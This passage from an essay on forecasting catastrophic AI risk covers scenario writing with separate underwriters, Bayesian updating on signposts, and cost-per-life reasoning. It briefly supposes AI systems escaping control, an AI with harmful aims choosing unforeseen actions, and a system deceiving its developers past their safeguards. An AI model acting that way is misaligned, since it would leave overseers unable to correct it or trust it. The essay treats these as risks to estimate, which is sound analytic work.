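It can also be hard to tell whether a signpost should raise or lower an estimate of risk. The few experts who answered the question about AI taking powers from citizens thought extinction would be more likely if this happened. But worried participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk expected to lower their estimates if AI killed large numbers of people, mainly because they thought the deaths would make leaders and the public take the danger seriously. A forecaster should write down the direction and size of each update beforehand,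 because afterwards she could find a good argument for either direction.

### Separate writers and underwriters

All of these methods start with dangers that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent system for finding more dangers. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and sends it to underwriters, who price insurance. They estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do, and they also keep track of real events. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and then repeats the process with a new story.

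The proposal divides catastrophic events into three classes: those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Writing a story moves an event from the third class to the second, so that someone can estimate its risk. An analyst who relies only on the record may assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible, a mistake Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

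The loss model comes from insurance. Catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and cause an average loss of ξ each. The expected annual loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss, added up over observed and imagined events:

λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined).

Suppose a country's power grid has a major failure once in ten years and each failure costs $2 billion, or $0.2 billion a year. The agency then writes a story in which AI agents attack the grid, and the underwriters correctly judge that such an attack would happen once in 100 years and cost $50 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. The total is $0.7 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues allow that an analyst who writes no stories might think of the attack anyway. If the chance of that is 30%, her estimate will be too low by 70% of $0.5 billion, or $0.35 billion a year, on average.

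Their result assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, but a good story could push all the errors the same way. If the story convinces the underwriters to expect an attack once in 20 years, they will price the attack at $2.5 billion a year. This is $2 billion too high, a much bigger mistake than leaving the attack out.

Carpenter and colleagues therefore have one person write the scenario and another estimate its probability. A writer who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is in a poor position to judge how likely it is, but an underwriter who had no part in writing it can give it a probability close to zero. This separation matters most for what they call a "red line event", one so costly or so likely that a regulator would delay or prohibit the technology. Without an independent estimate, a writer could trigger a ban by imagining a terrible enough event.

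An underwriter who didn't write the story can still be misled by it. The forecasters in Istanbul made their error with a scenario that someone else had written. The agency could check for the same error by sending the full story to one group of underwriters and only its outcome to another. If the group with the story gives the higher probability, at least one of the figures is wrong.

The American government already sends insurers vivid scenarios. In one, from its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, with the street corner, time of day and wind direction all specified. The government mainly asks insurers to estimate what they would lose if the bomb went off, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover. The exercise is therefore a much better precedent for estimating damage than for estimating how often an unprecedented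 event will occur.

Carpenter and colleagues warn that criminals might learn from the published stories, and that an AI system with harmful aims might choose an action that nobody had imagined. Some stories might have to stay secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to correct them. Carpenter and colleagues also assume in their model that catastrophes arrive independently, although one successful attack may inspire several more.

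No one has yet shown that any of the four procedures makes forecasts more accurate. Dark speculation is a formal proposal, and its inventors say the best way to see whether it is useful is to try it. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting and foresight methods, calls much of the field's research immature. The closest evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project's probability training, which improved forecasts of fairly ordinary events a few months ahead.

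### A starting range

A forecaster can still use the sound parts of these procedures by hand. Suppose she wants to estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

She starts with base rates, before reading any stories. The reference classes for AI give figures from below 0.1% to 25%, but these are for extinction and many have no deadline. Davidson's prior is easier to fit to a date. It gives AI an 8% chance of matching people at all intellectual tasks by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, which suggests roughly 10% by 2050. If there is then a 10% to 50% chance of a catastrophe following by 2050, the overall risk is 1% to 5%.

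She writes down 1% to 5% as her starting range. It could easily be wrong, since she made up the 10% and the 50%. But she can use it to see how much each later piece of information changes her estimate, and ask whether the change is justified.

### Weighing slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate the chance of such a catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers.

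| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2050 happen to match the forecaster's starting range, but this is weak confirmation, because the experts may have relied on similar comparisons. They are more useful for separating two questions that a story tends to run together: how fast AI will improve, and how dangerous it will be if it does. If she gives rapid progress a probability of w and slow progress the rest, the law of total probability gives

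P(catastrophe by 2050) = w × 5% + (1 − w) × 1%.

With a 20% weight on rapid progress, her estimate is 1.8%. If she then reads *AI 2027*, finds it convincing, and raises the weight to 60%, her estimate rises to 3.4%. It almost doubles only because she now thinks rapid progress is more likely, and not because she has changed her mind about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

She can then ask what justified the change. The names of the companies and the dates of the meetings can't support a 60% weight, but published measurements of how quickly AI is improving could, and so could a good argument that AI will speed up its own development.

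The formula also limits how much a story about rapid progress should raise her estimate. Even if she becomes certain of rapid progress, her estimate can't go above 5% without evidence about the later premises in Carlsmith's chain, such as whether people can control the systems.

Progress might also fall between slow and rapid. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to rapid progress, 30% to slow progress and 50% to something in between. If the intermediate world is as safe as the slow one, her total is 1.8%, and if it is as dangerous as the rapid one, her total is 3.8%. She has to estimate the intermediate risk herself, and if she puts it at 2%, her total is 2.3%. If she had left that world out, she would have had to divide its 50% between two descriptions that she didn't think fitted.

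Another problem with using the institute's figures in this way is that they are group medians, which need not combine like one person's probabilities. Here are three imaginary experts.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 5% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Ben | 20% | 2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Chloe | 10% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Median | 20% | 5% | 1% | 3.0% |

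Putting the first three medians into the formula gives 1.8%, but the median of the experts' own overall estimates is 3.0%. No expert on the list holds all the views in the bottom row. The forecaster can start with the medians, but she should then adjust them until they match her own beliefs, because probabilities have to be consistent with each other only when they belong to one person.

### Updating on signposts

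Suppose she gives rapid progress a 25% weight and drops the intermediate world to keep the arithmetic simple. Her estimate is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%, or 2%. She then chooses three signposts. Each has a 60% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if one isn't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3.

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. Her 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. If all three signposts appear and they are independent, she multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and gets 0.55, a probability of about 36%.

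Such a large change should make her suspicious. Three signposts from the same story often have the same cause, as the tournament's AI test results did, so she should estimate the chance of seeing all three together. If that chance is 50% when a catastrophe is coming and 10% when it isn't, she should multiply her odds by 5, not 27. Her odds then rise to 0.102 and her estimate to about 9%, instead of the 36% she got by treating the signposts as independent.

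If a signpost does not appear by its deadline, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, and she has to lower her estimate from 2% to about 1%.

She must also check what each signpost is evidence for. Many of the events people watch are signs of rapid progress and have no other connection with catastrophe. For example, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. Suppose losses above $45 billion have a 60% chance if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is again 3, but it applies to the odds of rapid progress, not the odds of catastrophe.

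If she saw such losses, she would raise the weight she gives to rapid progress from 25% to 50%, and her estimate of a catastrophe would rise from 2% to 3%. If she treated the losses as direct evidence of a coming catastrophe instead, her estimate would rise to almost 6%. The gap between the two estimates grows as she sees more signposts.

| What she sees | If it is evidence of a coming catastrophe | If it is only evidence of rapid progress |
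|---|---|---|
| One signpost worth 3 | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Three overlapping signposts, jointly worth 5 | 9% | 3.5% |
| Three independent signposts worth 3 each | 36% | 4.6% |

AI would break programming records in a scenario where it masters programming, then science, and then destroys humanity, but it would also break them in a scenario where everything goes well. The first scenario still makes every new record look like a step towards destruction. Events that would distinguish the two scenarios, such as a system deceiving its developers in a way that their safeguards miss, are harder to define and observe, and a developer may have reasons not to report them.

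### Checking the estimate

Several easy checks guard against the errors that stories cause. The forecaster has already used one by estimating the broad outcome before reading about any particular route to it. She can also estimate the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the institute's median expert put this at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. If her figure for AI is higher than her figure for all causes, she has made the same kind of error as the groups in Istanbul.

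She should also include a line for "everything else". Suppose she has allowed 5% for a catastrophe under rapid progress and wants to divide it among causes. She might give 1.5% to an engineered disease, 1.5% to AI systems that escape control, 0.5% to attacks on power and water supplies, and 1.5% to everything else. Because she fixed the total first, she has to take the probability for any new cause from "everything else" or another line. Tetlock's experts, whose totals reached 158%, had no such limit. If a new cause convinces her that the 5% itself was too low, she can raise it, but she has to do so openly and give a reason.

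After reading a story of catastrophe, she should write an equally detailed one in which no catastrophe happens. The median expert's 5% implies that nineteen out of twenty rapid worlds reach 2050 without a catastrophe on this scale, but few people describe such a world. In her story, an AI system causes an accident at a chemical plant in 2029 that kills 60 people. The United States blocks the release of the next model, engineers spend two years finding the fault, and nothing worse follows. Parts of this story are quite likely. For example, the institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

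The details of the safe story are no more probable than those of the frightening one, so she shouldn't lower her estimate just because the safe story reads well. Its purpose is comparison. If both stories begin with the same rapid progress, she can find where they diverge and focus on estimating what happens there. In this case, they diverge on whether the accident comes early enough, and alarms people enough, to make them act.

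Finally, she should report a range along with the inputs behind it.

| | Weight on rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Central | 25% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| High | 60% | 15% | 3% | 10% |

If she reports only "2%", readers can't tell whether she counted cases or guessed. With the table, a reader who disagrees can say which input is wrong. The range shows that her central figure could be off by a factor of five or ten even if her arithmetic is correct. The truth may still lie outside the range, and people tend to make such ranges too narrow.

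### When to rely on the record

How much a forecaster should rely on base rates depends on how many relevant cases she has. The formula for events that have never happened can express this. Suppose a careful scenario analysis suggests an annual probability of p, and she thinks the analysis is worth as much as m years of observation. If the event has happened in s of n years, her estimate is

(s + m × p) / (n + m).

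For example, engineers might work through the ways a virus could escape from a new type of laboratory and conclude that the chance is 5% a year. An analyst treats their work as equivalent to one escape in 20 years of operation. After ten years without an escape, her estimate is 1/30, or 3.3%, and the engineers' analysis still has twice the weight of the record. After 500 years of combined operation across many such laboratories, with one escape, her estimate is 2/520, or about 0.4%. By then it depends almost entirely on the record, however convincing the escape scenario is.

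She has to choose m by judgement, guided by how the analysts reached their figure. Their scenario may be worth many years of observation if they tested the filters and measured how often the doors fail, but a sequence of events made up by a novelist may be worth less than one year. The formula also shows clearly when someone is treating a story as worth 1,000 years of data.

A historical record helps estimate current risk only if conditions have stayed roughly the same. A hospital may have gone 30 years without losing power for a day, but if builders moved the fuel pumps to the basement last spring, those years can't be used to predict what a flood would do now. A scenario that identifies such a change deserves more weight than the record, provided someone has confirmed that the change took place.

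For train cancellations and most political events, a forecaster should start close to the base rate and adjust it only a little in response to a scenario. The base rate is a much weaker guide to the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, because the record is short and the systems keep changing. But a weak base rate doesn't make a scenario accurate. If nobody can test the scenario's steps either, she should widen her range of estimates and leave its centre about where it was.

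### Acting on a small probability

A low estimate of the risk can still justify expensive precautions. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 2% chance of losing that many is an expected loss of 16 million lives. Suppose a safety programme costs $50 billion and cuts the risk from 2% to 1.8%. It would save 1.6 million lives on average, at about $31,000 each. Rich countries often write safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved.

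The decision would be the same even if the estimate were badly wrong. If the risk is 0.2%, the bottom of her range, the cost rises to about $310,000 per life, which is still low by those standards. At 10%, the top of the range, it is about $6,000. An official who only needs to decide on this programme can stop arguing about whether the risk is 1% or 5% and ask instead whether the programme would reduce it by a tenth, since she has even less evidence about that than about the risk.

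Precautions can also cause deaths. If the programme delayed medicines that would have saved two million people, it would do more harm than good at a risk of 2%, and more good than harm at 10%. The disagreement about the estimate would then matter again, so the official would have reason to pay for better signposts first.

A terrible outcome does not justify unlimited expense either. If the chance of the catastrophe were one in a billion, the same programme would save less than a tenth of one life on average, at a cost of more than $600 billion per life, even though the description of the catastrophe could be identical in both cases.
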